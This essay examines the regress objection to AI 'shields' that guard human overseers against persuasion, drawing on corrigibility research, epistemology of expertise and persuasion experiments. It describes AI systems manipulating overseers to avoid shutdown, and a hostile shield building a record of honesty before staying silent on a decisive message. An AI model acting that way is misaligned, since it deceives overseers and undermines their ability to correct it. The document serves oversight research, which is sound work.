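# The regress objection to AI shields that protect overseers from persuasion

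## What is an AI shield for overseers, and why might one be needed?

An AI shield is an AI system that stands between a person overseeing another AI and the messages that reach that person, to protect them from manipulation. Many plans for keeping powerful AI safe depend on a person reading what an AI has produced, or hearing its case for doing something, and deciding whether to approve. A shield could keep that decision sound, but it could also become another influence on it, which gives rise to the regress objection.

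### What an overseer does

An overseer is a person with the authority to approve, correct or shut down an AI system. Examples include an engineer who decides whether a coding agent may read a company's files and a manager who decides whether a newly trained model is ready for the public. An attacker is whoever tries to manipulate the overseer. The attacker may be the AI being overseen, someone else's AI, or a person using an AI.

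Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or decisions through communication, whether with good reasons or bad ones. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion in much the same way. The distinction matters for shields because an overseer has to stay open to rational persuasion, since one who ignores all evidence is no better at the job than one who accepts any argument.

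An overseer's authority to say no does little good if an attacker can talk them out of using it. Even if a shutdown switch works perfectly and the AI can't disable it, the overseer won't press it if the AI convinces them that some alarming log entries are a harmless bug. To an outsider, the system would seem to have worked as designed, because a responsible person looked at the evidence and made a decision. Engineers can test a switch by pressing it, but they have no equally simple way to test whether a decision not to press it was sound.

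*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses a small mathematical model to explain why an AI would want to influence that decision. The AI acts once, its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. It receives one payoff for doing its ordinary work if nobody presses the button, and another for shutting down if somebody does.

Some invented figures show how an AI could have an incentive to manipulate its programmers. Suppose its ordinary work is worth 100 to it, shutting down is worth nothing, and the programmers are as likely as not to press the shutdown button. If the AI leaves them alone, it can expect 50. If it can persuade them in a way that lowers the value of its work to 98 but cuts the chance of a shutdown to one in ten, it can expect nine tenths of 98, or about 88. Manipulation remains the better option for the AI as long as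 the reward for shutting down is below 95.5.

A very large reward for shutting down creates the opposite problem, because the AI then has a reason to get its programmers to press the button, if necessary by doing something harmful enough to frighten them. Soares and colleagues could balance the two payoffs in the simplest version of their model, but none of the methods they examined met all their conditions for safe behaviour. Their argument concerns AIs that maximise a fixed measure of success and are intelligent enough to consider manipulating their programmers, so it may not fully apply to today's language models.

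### Weak and strong corrigibility

The same paper introduced the idea of corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its overseers correct it or shut it down. By the paper's definition, a corrigible AI must "at least tolerate and preferably assist" their attempts to do so, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. A weakly corrigible AI merely doesn't resist correction, while a strongly corrigible one helps, for instance by repairing a broken shutdown button or telling someone about it.

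Later writers have built on the strong form. Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, described AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in effective control. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility the AI's overriding objective, so that its purpose is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it.

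Weak corrigibility may keep an AI from manipulating its overseer, but it gives the AI no reason to act as a shield when a rival company's AI tries to talk the overseer into something foolish. A strongly corrigible AI does have a reason, because an overseer under someone else's influence is badly placed to notice and fix the AI's faults. Protecting the overseer's judgment is therefore part of helping with correction, and the AI doesn't need to be given it as a separate task.

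An obedient AI could still manipulate its overseer. Max Harms, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal, describes an AI that is ordered to shut down but would rather keep running. It may reasonably check that it has understood the order. Several ways of asking would look proper to a human observer, but some of them would lead the overseer to cancel the order. The rule "follow instructions" does not, on its own, determine which question the AI should ask. The online essay *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* raises a related worry about an AI that must do whatever its overseer says and also has a deep model of that person's psychology. Such an AI would never need to disobey if it could influence its next order.

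Harms explains the strong form through stories about Cora, an imaginary, perfectly corrigible AI who is something like a household servant, and her overseer, Prince. The stories illustrate how such an AI should behave, but Harms is clear that they don't explain how to build one. Three of the stories are relevant to shields.

In "Protectiveness", Cora finds a rusty nail sticking out of the garage wall. If Prince injured himself on it, he might fall very ill or die, and then he could not correct her. She checks that she can take the nail out without harming the wall and put it back if he wants it there. Then she removes it, stores it safely and tells him. She protects Prince because her correction depends on him, not out of kindness, and the same reasoning applies to his mind. If Prince were persuaded by an attacker to ignore Cora's faults, he would be about as little use for correcting her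 as if he were ill.

"Infohazard Caution" takes that step. (An infohazard is information that can do harm even if it is true.) Cora comes to believe she has strong evidence that the god Prince worships does not exist. From what she knows of him, she thinks the news might leave him depressed or unable to function normally. She doesn't trust this guess, so she asks him in general terms how she should handle such information. She would have told him the news directly if he had said to, but he tells her to consult a trusted friend of his about how to pass it on without harm.

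Cora temporarily withholds something important because she predicts how Prince would react to it. This seems acceptable because he knows such information may exist and sets the rule for handling it. But he sets that rule without knowing what it will apply to, and in answer to a question Cora worded. So even a shield this scrupulous has some influence over what its overseer learns and when.

The third story, "Non-Manipulation", shows a limit on how Cora may help Prince. Prince likes to get drunk on Friday nights, which makes him worse at correcting Cora for the evening and more likely to fall ill in the long run. She could ignore the habit, suggest that he stop and offer him a drug she has discovered that removes the desire for alcohol, or give him the drug secretly. She suspects that he would be glad afterwards if she gave it to him secretly, but she decides against it because it might amount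 to shifting power from him to her. She makes the suggestion openly instead. Prince refuses and asks her to be even more averse to changing his values without his consent.

So a strongly corrigible AI has a reason to guard its overseer's mind and a reason to be wary of doing so. Harms answers that Cora should protect Prince by means that he can see and refuse. This works in the stories because the reader is told Cora's thoughts and so knows that she is sincere. A real overseer could judge an AI only by its behaviour and its own account of that behaviour.

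### Two ways AI could damage human judgment

In 2018, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, described two problems that a shield would have to handle. The first involves no intent to harm. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and people can construct inputs, called adversarial examples, to make them fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses. An AI sincerely trying to help could give people so much power, so fast, that their moral development cannot keep up. It could also offer them pleasures far more addictive than social media or, at their own request, produce moral or philosophical arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. An AI trying to work out what people most want might in effect be searching for inputs on which their judgment fails.

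The second problem is deliberate manipulation. Dai expected a world with many AIs, some with their own goals and some loyal to other owners. Each owner would have an incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in ways that benefit the owner, even if the victims lose more than the owner gains. Dai also thought the attacker has the easier task, because an attacker can check whether the target's values have changed, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

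Dai noted that cutting off all outside contact is one defence that does not depend on making this distinction. People would have to be isolated from other humans too, since any of them might unknowingly pass on an AI's message. Isolation would protect people's values from attack but sacrifice their moral development, which depends on hearing from others. It is even less suitable for overseers, who cannot oversee anything without receiving messages. A shield is an attempt at something between isolation and unrestricted contact.

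A shield can look for signs of a hidden goal in a deliberate attacker. A sincere AI with a bad argument has no hidden goal, so the shield would have to judge the argument itself or predict how it will affect the reader.

Dai's argument relies on an analogy between minds and machine-learning systems, and it concerns AI far more capable than any in use in 2018. Wachowiak and colleagues tested an actual chatbot with a hidden goal and found that it could steer many people's choices in short role-played tasks, which is a much smaller effect than corrupting their values.

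### Five degrees of power

Proposals for shields differ most in how much the shield may do to a message before the overseer sees it. From least to most intervention, the shield can warn the overseer about the message, summarise it, rewrite it, block it and tell the overseer, or block it silently.

**A shield that warns** leaves the message alone and adds a comment. Wachowiak and colleagues built one called a warden, a second language model that follows the conversation between a person and a chatbot. After each of the chatbot's messages, the warden either sends the person a private note or sends nothing. It cannot stop or change anything, and the person is free to ignore it. In one of their scenarios, a coding assistant helping someone set up a website tries to get permission to read and alter everything in that person's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. The warden's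 role is to point out the pressure, and the person still decides whether to grant permission.

**A shield that summarises** gives the overseer a shorter version of the original, which stays available. For example, an AI might reduce a research system's 60-page case for its own release to one page for the manager who must approve the release. The manager can still read the full document, but the summary is meant to make that unnecessary in most cases.

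**A shield that rewrites** replaces the original wording with its own. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, an online list of possible defences against AI that is somewhat superhuman at persuasion, suggests having a weaker model rephrase whatever a stronger model writes before people read it. This is meant to keep the content while removing the persuasive force of the exact phrasing. The weaker model need not recognise manipulation to disrupt it, which is useful if, as the list assumes, neither people nor automated systems can easily detect manipulation.

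**A shield that blocks openly** holds back a message and tells the overseer. The same list includes a proposal to limit a powerful AI's output to mathematical proofs, code and scientific text. A shield could enforce that limit by replacing anything else with a notice. The overseer would then know the rule and see each time the shield applied it.

A shield **blocks silently** if it removes material without leaving a trace. *Methods of defense against AGI manipulation*, another online proposal, calls for a filter in the operators' communication system that removes emotional appeals and blocks psychological attacks. If the filter does not mark its cuts, an operator who reads a calm and reasonable message cannot tell whether the AI wrote it that way.

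| Power | What reaches the overseer | What the overseer can notice without the shield's help |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | The whole message and the shield's comment | Anything in the message |
| Summarises | A shorter version, with the original on request | Omissions and slants, by reading the original |
| Rewrites | The new wording only | Passages that make no sense, but not what has changed |
| Blocks openly | A notice that the shield has held something back | That something is missing, but not what it was |
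| Blocks silently | Nothing | Nothing |

This ordering is approximate. A shield that changes the meaning of content when rewriting it could do more damage than one that openly blocks content, because the overseer at least knows that something was blocked. Still, more powerful shields generally leave overseers with less to check them against.

They may still want the stronger powers. A warning helps only if a person can read a manipulative message and the warning beside it, then weigh the two sensibly. People can reasonably be expected to do this when the message comes from a chatbot trying to get access to some files. They may not be able to if a far more capable AI can write an argument that convinces nearly everyone who reads it, because the warning would come too late. The case for letting the shield decide what the overseer sees therefore gets stronger as the threat grows.

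Even the mildest shield influences the overseer, because a warning is a message meant to change a decision. The regress objection is that if a capable enough AI can persuade overseers of anything, so can a capable enough shield, and the overseers cannot rely on their own judgment to tell whether the shield is manipulating them. A second shield to watch the first would need its own check, and so would a third, with no evident place to stop.

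## What does the regress objection say, and does its conclusion follow?

The regress objection runs several claims together, and some are stronger than others. In steps, the argument is:

1. A capable enough attacker can persuade overseers of anything.
2. Overseers therefore can't rely on their own judgment of its messages, so they need a shield.
3. The shield influences them too, whether it warns, summarises, rewrites or blocks.
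4. A shield capable enough to stop such an attacker could persuade them that it is a good shield when it is a bad one.
5. They therefore cannot verify that the shield is good.
6. The problem of oversight has therefore moved from the attacker to the shield, and remains unsolved.

In this argument, a good shield deals with manipulative messages and leaves honest ones alone. A bad shield may have a hidden goal or may just do the job poorly. An attacker can persuade overseers "of anything" if, for every claim, some message would lead them to accept it. Whether people are this persuadable is an empirical question, but we can test the argument's logic by assuming they are.

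Suppose the manager deciding whether to release a research system reads a shield's one-page summary of the system's 60-page case. She wonders whether the summary leaves out something damaging, so she asks the shield, which reassures her. She can't tell from this answer whether the shield is good, because a bad but persuasive shield would also have reassured her.

Part of this worry appears in legal scholarship. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers how people could supervise AI agents that act too fast and on too large a scale for any human to follow. He thinks using other AI agents to monitor them is promising but possibly dangerous, because the monitoring agents are "susceptible to the same risks as other AI agents". He is writing about monitoring in general, not shields against persuasion, and he doesn't conclude that monitoring is futile. His point supports the claim that a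 shield may share the faults of the AI it guards against, but not the further claim that overseers could never find out whether it does.

### An endless series, a circle and an arbitrary stop

Ancient sceptics had already distinguished the three forms that the manager's difficulty can take. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus lists five "modes", or patterns of argument for suspending judgment. According to the encyclopedia entry *Agrippa (c. 50 BCE–c. 150 CE)*, the modes are traditionally credited to a philosopher called Agrippa, although Sextus gives no name. Three of them make up what is now called Agrippa's trilemma. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's version, anyone who insists that every belief must rest on a reason faces an infinite regress, an ungrounded belief or circular reasoning.

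In an endless series of proofs, each one needs another, so the argument has no starting point. Similarly, the manager asks a second shield about the first, a third about the second, and so on. She will never have infinitely many shields, but the objection is that however many she has, the newest is as unchecked as the first one was.

In a circular argument, the support for a claim depends on the claim itself. Sextus imagines someone who settles disputes about the senses by appealing to thought, and disputes about thought by appealing to the senses. The support is also circular when a shield reports on its own accuracy or when two shields certify each other.

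The manager makes an arbitrary stop if she declares the third shield trustworthy and asks nothing more. Sextus makes two objections to this kind of stop, and both apply well to shields. The first is that anyone else has just as much right to assume the opposite. The second is that if people may assume whatever they need, they might as well assume the answer to the original question. If the manager may trust the third shield without checking it, she could have trusted the first in the same way, or trusted the research system itself and used no shields.

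A company can end the regress at any point by not adding another checker, but it then has to explain why it stopped there. If the explanation comes from the shields themselves, the reasoning is circular. The company needs a reason from outside the checkers to trust one of them.

The endless series is also the least realistic of these problems. William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, points out that people have a limited number of sources of belief. Someone who keeps asking what supports each source will soon return to one they have already used. The supply of AI systems good enough to act as shields is also limited, so a company that kept adding them would soon be using one closely related to a system already in the chain.

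Sextus thought these patterns should lead people to suspend judgment, not to deny the claim. They give the manager no reason to think her shield is bad. But she can't suspend judgment as a philosopher can, because she has to read the research system's case either with the shield or without it. Reading it without the shield leaves her exposed to the attacker, so doubting the shield is not by itself a reason to remove it.

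### Can a shield's own record support it?

Alston shows that the obvious way to decide whether to trust something, looking at how well it has done so far, can be circular without anyone noticing. Suppose you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I want to know whether your eyesight is reliable. If I look out of the window myself, I am relying on eyesight too. A camera doesn't help, since somebody has to look at the photograph. If I check a large sample of such beliefs and find that 97% are true, I seem to have strong evidence that the senses are reliable, but I could collect it only by trusting the senses.

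Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. It differs from logical circularity, in which the conclusion appears among the premises. The reliability of the senses is not a premise of the goldfinch survey, but the person conducting it has to act as if the senses are reliable. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use information from that source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives perception, memory, introspection and reasoning as examples.

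A shield could become basic for its overseers. Suppose the manager reviews the shield's log of 1,000 messages, which flags 40 as manipulative and explains each decision, and she agrees with nearly all the explanations. If the log is her only evidence, she has learned little about the shield, because a bad shield could have left out its mistakes or explained them persuasively. If she or a colleague can also see the original messages, the shield is not basic. Perception is basic because of how human beings are made, but a company can choose whether its shield is basic.

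Alston thinks a circular argument can still support its conclusion if the person making it is justified in believing the premises. In his view, a person can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that sight is reliable. They can then use what they have seen to support the belief that it is.

This defence is of limited use to the manager. Alston accepts that a circular argument cannot rationally win over someone who doubts the source in practice as well as in theory. The manager is in that position when she is deciding whether to install the shield, since she hasn't yet begun to rely on it. She also doesn't have to rely on it the way everyone has to rely on their senses, because she can refuse it or choose another.

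Another part of Alston's paper helps the shield's defenders. He imagines a person having to show that a belief is justified, then show the same for everything used to justify it, and so on until no question remains. He calls the result "fully reflective justification" and argues that no belief can have it. People can show that any particular belief is justified, as thoroughly as they like, but they can't do the same for everything that belief depends on.

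The word "verify" in the regress objection can mean two things. It can mean checking everything involved in the check, which overseers certainly cannot do for a shield. But they can't do that for a smoke alarm or a bank balance either, so this is no special fault in shields. "Verify" can also mean checking well enough to act, and the trilemma does not show that overseers can't do that. With this second meaning, the objection has to rest on what is unusual about shields, which is that the thing being examined can influence the examiner.

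### Why "could persuade" is not enough

The argument's weakest step is the inference from "the shield could persuade them" to "they cannot verify it". Some message might convince the manager that a bad shield is good, but that does not mean her shield is sending it. A skilled enough forger could make a banknote that would fool any shopkeeper, but shopkeepers still catch plenty of forged notes because most forgers aren't that skilled.

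Alston counts a source as reliable if it mostly produces true beliefs in the kinds of situation people normally meet, even if it would fail in a world run by a deceiving demon. By this definition, the manager's judgment of shields could be reliable even if some strange sequence of words would overturn it, provided she is unlikely to come across it.

A hostile shield would search for a message that the overseer would never meet by chance, and if the shield is a capable AI, she may see that message on the first day. The risk therefore depends on how often bad shields would find such a message and send it.

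In a hypothetical case, overseers examine 100 good shields and 100 bad ones. They approve 90 of the good ones. They also mistakenly approve every bad shield that sends a message certain to win them over, and one in five of the other bad ones.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 bad shields send such a message. The overseers approve all 20, along with 16 of the other 80 bad shields and 90 good ones. About 71% of the 126 approved shields are then good, so the overseers' imperfect judgment still improves on the 50% they would expect from picking at random. If all 100 bad shields send such a message, the overseers approve them all. Only 90 of the 190 approved shields are then good, or about 47%, which is slightly worse than picking at random.

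More generally, approval is evidence that a shield is good only if overseers are more likely to approve good shields than bad ones:

P(approval | good shield) > P(approval | bad shield)

If overseers can be persuaded of anything, the probability on the right could be as high as 1, but the premise gives no reason to think it is. How high it is depends on how capable the shields are, whether the bad ones have any reason to seek approval, and whether they get the chance. A shield that is bad because its makers built it carelessly may have no reason to persuade anyone.

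The manager might still object that she can't tell which group she is in. She would feel just as sure of her judgment if a bad shield had won her over, so her confidence is poor evidence. But a company could estimate how often its overseers approve bad shields by giving them some that it has deliberately made bad, and the estimate wouldn't depend on how sure they feel. It would be useful for shields about as persuasive as the ones in the trial, but much less useful for a far more capable shield.

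### Three unstated assumptions

For the conclusion to follow, a defender of the regress objection has to add that a bad shield would send a message that persuades the overseer, and that nothing else would reveal that the shield is bad. These additions involve at least three assumptions about how overseers and shields work together.

**The shield may not control every channel.** The manager could read the 60-page original, look at the research system's test results or phone a colleague who has read both. A bad shield would have to account for anything she might learn this way. A shield that only adds warnings has little control over these channels, while one that silently filters everything the company's staff send one another has a great deal.

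However, the other channels limit the shield's influence only if the manager uses them. If the summary is so convenient that she never opens the original, the shield has almost as much influence over her as if the original were unavailable. She needs to read at least some originals that the shield did not choose for her.

**The objection assumes that overseers judge the shield only after it has had a chance to influence them.** But a company can have people examine the shield before anyone depends on it, and can choose examiners who have never read anything it wrote. A manager can also write down beforehand what would make her remove the shield, such as missing two out of ten manipulative messages in a monthly trial.

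A written rule offers some protection, because a shield then has to persuade her to break a commitment as well as to change her mind. But if a shield can persuade her of anything, it can persuade her that this month's trial was unfair and the rule doesn't apply. The rule would be safer if someone the shield never addresses were in charge of it.

A tester can check a shield without relying on what it says about itself. In the manager's story, checking the shield means asking it questions and weighing its answers. A tester could instead send it 50 messages, half of them manipulative, and count how many it flags, much as people test a smoke alarm by holding something smoky underneath and waiting for the noise. The tester needs only the count, however eloquent the shield is. Such a test covers only manipulation that the testers know how to produce, and a shield that recognised the test might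 behave better than usual, but neither weakness depends on the shield persuading anyone.

The objection also depends on the assumption that a shield capable of stopping the attacker could persuade the overseers of anything. That may be true of a shield that has to understand and refute a brilliant argument, but it seems less plausible for one that only rewords messages and doesn't need to recognise manipulation. If a shield lacks that persuasive power, overseers can examine it much as they would any other software.

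With these gaps filled, the reasoning is valid. If a bad shield would find and send a message that wins the overseers' approval, and they learn about the shield only from what it sends them, then their approval is not useful evidence about the shield. This conclusion is limited to overseers who get all their information through a filter that doesn't disclose what it filters out, and who have nobody outside to ask. It therefore doesn't cover overseers who use a warden like the one Wachowiak and colleagues tested, which left the whole conversation in view and added private notes.

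### When moving the problem is progress

The objection concludes that the problem has moved and remains unsolved. That can be true even when the change is a worthwhile improvement. A person who puts a lock on the front door has to guard the key instead of the house, but the lock still helps because a key is much easier to look after than a house.

A shield could be easier to check than the messages it handles. An attacker may send thousands of new messages, each tailored to the moment, and the overseers have to judge them as they arrive. The shield can be a single program that stays the same for months, so its owners can run it on the same message a hundred times, compare two versions, and take as long as they like before relying on it. They can also choose who builds it, though they often can't choose who attacks them.

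An imperfectly checked shield may then be better than none. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker succeeds in 30% of its attempts when the overseers have no shield. With a good shield it succeeds in 5%, and with a bad one in 80%, because the overseers have relaxed. If there is a one in ten chance that the shield is bad, the attacker's overall rate of success is 12.5%:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%

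On these figures, the shield is worth having if the chance that it is bad is below one in three. The overseers need some reason beyond the shield's own assurance to believe the chance is that low, but they don't need to be certain that the shield is good.

The new problem can also be larger than the old one. A shield that is as capable as the attacker, and as hard to understand, gives the overseers a second AI to judge and makes the first no easier. People are also likely to trust a shield more than they would trust a stranger's AI, because its purpose is to protect them. Kolt warns that if monitoring agents lead people to trust and depend on AI more, a failure could have wide and lasting effects. In the example, a shield that protected against small deceptions and then helped with a catastrophic one would do more harm than its average performance suggests.

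### Everyone relies on experts they cannot check

Another reply is that the regress objection proves too much. Patients can't check most of what their doctors tell them, and a persuasive doctor could talk many of them into the wrong treatment. If that were enough to make it unreasonable to rely on experts, hardly anyone could reasonably believe anything about medicine, engineering or law.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) argues that such reliance is rational and unavoidable. His examples include his own beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, neither of which he could support with his own evidence. A layperson often has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons, without knowing those reasons or being able to follow them. Hardwig also argues that thinking for oneself can be irrational if it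 replaces an informed opinion with a crude one.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data took about 50 physicists and perhaps 50 years of combined work, and analysing it took more. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number in the paper. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, but Hardwig thinks it would be strange to conclude that the team had learned nothing.

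Hardwig also discusses something very like a chain of shields. If I doubt my doctor, I can ask other doctors about her, but then I am relying on them and have, in his words, "only extended and refined this reliance". Hardwig holds that such a chain is sound if it ends with someone who has the evidence, even if the person at the other end never sees it.

Hardwig holds that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert believes. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects this restriction on what counts as evidence but agrees that people depend heavily on experts. The dispute matters less to an overseer than to a philosopher, because both sides accept that a person can have good grounds for relying on someone whose work they can't check.

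Those grounds might include the five kinds of evidence that Alvin Goldman (2001) lists in *Experts*. A novice choosing between two people who both claim expertise but disagree can consider their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record.

Goldman thinks the record may be the best of these, and he explains how a novice can use it without becoming an expert. Only a specialist can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps making correct predictions of this kind must know something the rest of us don't. Similarly, I can tell that a technician understands air conditioning when a broken unit starts working again, even if I don't know what was wrong with it.

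This reply defeats the simplest form of the regress objection. People can reasonably trust someone who knows more than they do, who could deceive them, and whose methods they can't follow. Overseers may be able to trust a shield on similar grounds. But Hardwig and Goldman are writing about human experts, and the grounds for trust they describe depend on facts about people that may not hold for AI.

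### Where the comparison with experts breaks down

Human experts mostly have comparable abilities, so a dishonest one risks being caught by the others. Hardwig thinks that bias and bad faith matter less when experts argue among themselves, because their peers can test the arguments and will detect both. A shield far more capable than any human would have no human peers, so only other AIs could examine its reasoning closely, and the overseers would then have to decide whether to trust those AIs.

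Human experts can also be only so persuasive. Even a charming fraud fails to convince many patients and most colleagues, and news of the failures spreads. The regress objection assumes that this limit no longer holds. If so, the shield's arguments are nearly useless as evidence of its quality. Goldman already warns novices against being too impressed by quick, smooth answers, since these can come from practice at debating as well as from knowledge.

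Agreement among rival experts adds evidence only if the experts are partly independent. Goldman uses probability theory to show why a guru's devoted followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. The same reasoning applies to two shields. Suppose that half of all messages are manipulative and that a shield clears 90% of the honest ones and 30% of the manipulative ones. A message it clears has a 75% chance of being honest. If a second shield has the same clearance rates but makes its mistakes independently, a message that both clear has a 90% chance of being honest. If the second shield copies the first, the chance stays at 75%.

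Goldman shows that a second opinion is worthless if the person giving it is just as likely to go along with the first opinion when it is wrong as when it is right, even if they only go along with it some of the time. An overseer who has bought shields from two companies therefore needs to know more than how often the shields agree. If both companies built on the same underlying model, the same messages may fool both shields.

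Knowing an expert's interests can help a novice a good deal. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Similarly, overseers can be more suspicious of a shield made by the company whose AI they are overseeing than of one made by a company with nothing to gain. But an AI can also have goals that its makers did not intend, and looking into its owners' interests won't reveal those.

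Penalties also help keep human experts honest. A doctor who misleads patients may lose her licence, money and reputation. Kolt points out that AI agents do not by default care about money, freedom or reputation, so such threats may have no effect on them. He also doubts that it would be wise to make them care. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

That leaves the shield's track record, which helps only if failures are eventually discovered. People can see whether a predicted eclipse happens and feel whether an air conditioner cools the room, but successful manipulation can be much harder to notice. If an attacker gets past the shield and persuades the manager to release a flawed research system, she may still believe her decision was sound and count the case as one of the shield's successes. Some bad decisions are discovered, for instance when the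 released system causes an accident, but by then it may be too late to choose a better shield.

A hostile shield could also deliberately build a record of honesty. It might report every attempt to sell the manager unsuitable software, then stay quiet about the one message that mattered to it. She would have years of records of good service, but only on decisions where the shield had nothing to gain by misleading her.

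These difficulties affect some shields more than others. Someone using an ordinary language model to watch a chatbot can read both sides of the conversation, ask human specialists about the advice, and often find out within days whether it was any good. The manager's situation becomes more like the one the regress objection describes as the shield becomes more capable than the people around her and its mistakes become harder to see. If her company planted test messages, she would have a better record of the shield's accuracy, because someone would know in advance which messages were manipulative.

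## Can people be persuaded of anything?

The regress objection starts from the claim that a capable enough attacker can persuade overseers of anything. This claim has at least three versions of differing strength, and experiments have tested only the weaker ones.

**Total persuadability**, the version used in the objection, means that some message could bring any person to accept any claim. **High persuadability** means that an attacker with enough time and information about the people it talks to can greatly shift the views of most of them. **Measurable persuadability** means only that an attacker can shift average opinion by a detectable amount.

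*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) uses the term super-persuasion for an AI's ability to "reliably convince most humans of any viewpoint within a single conversation". This falls somewhere between the total and high versions. The paper is mainly about current and near-future AI, and treats super-persuasion as something much more advanced systems might develop.

The steps of the regress objection require different degrees of persuadability. A shield can influence its overseers if people are just measurably persuadable, because its comments only have to change a decision sometimes. Overseers can also need a shield without being totally persuadable, since an attacker that persuades one manager in ten already has a serious chance of getting a dangerous system released.

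The claim that overseers can't verify the shield is far more demanding, because it requires bad shields to win approval about as often as good ones. Even if people are highly persuadable, some may still see through some bad shields. But the claim doesn't require people to be persuadable about everything. Someone could be impossible to sway on religion and politics and still be easy to convince that a shield is working well.

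### How far AI moves people in experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In most of these, a participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had.

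Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with an AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite debaters, who included four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people recruited online by 4.7. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. That is a large effect for one short conversation, but about half of the opponents still did not support the proposal.

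The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An overseer might therefore remove much of an AI's advantage by limiting how much it can write and how fast, without having to judge its arguments.

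Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This failure matters more for oversight than the shift in opinion, because an overseer should change her mind when she has good reasons to.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares how often persuaders succeeded when arguing for true and false answers. Human persuaders succeeded 59% of the time with true answers and 34% with false ones. Language models succeeded 81% and 71% of the time, so they were more persuasive overall and the truth made less difference. In the first trials, the models succeeded with 82% of true answers and 60% of false ones. By the final trials, the figures were 81% and 78%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

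An experiment on sabotage comes closer to an overseer's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among studies of AI manipulation. The experiment's 108 participants worked for half an hour on realistic tasks involving 40,000 words of documents, with money at stake. AI that was trying to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The manager with a 60-page case to read is in a similar position, because she can't check everything herself and has to rely on someone's account of it.

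### Do time and personal information help the attacker?

The claim that people are highly persuadable assumes an attacker that has time and knows its target. In experiments so far, neither advantage has helped much. Bengio and colleagues report that some studies found personalised messages about 3 points more persuasive, while others found little or no benefit.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of AI persuasion over time. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

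Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. (The 13-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found is on a 0–100 scale of agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures.) The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, so the result is about slow, opportunistic influence and doesn't show what eight weeks of open argument would do.

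Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies but finds no evidence of this outside them, even though every political campaign could use it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

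These are good reasons to be optimistic about voters, but they are much less reassuring about overseers. The manager's job is to read the research system's case for release, so the attacker has her attention from the start. Her situation is closer to the open conversation than to the eight covert weeks.

The manager also gets less protection than a voter does from persuasion wearing off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A voter persuaded in spring may well have returned to their earlier view by the autumn election. But an attacker needs the manager to stay convinced only until she approves the release, so changing her mind a month later may be too late.

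### Why averages cannot settle the strongest version

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that 26% of people moved 50 points and the rest didn't move at all. An attacker would find the second case far more useful, because it could look for the overseer who was easiest to move. Figures for individuals help a little to distinguish the two cases. In election studies covered in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots shifted opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points, and roughly one in ten respondents there changed how they intended to vote.

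Even complete data on individuals wouldn't prove total persuadability, because that would mean people can be persuaded of any claim. Most of these experiments used political proposals on which reasonable people disagree, and Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters pick the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively. Success with such proposals is weak evidence that an AI could convince an engineer that a log file in front of her doesn't exist.

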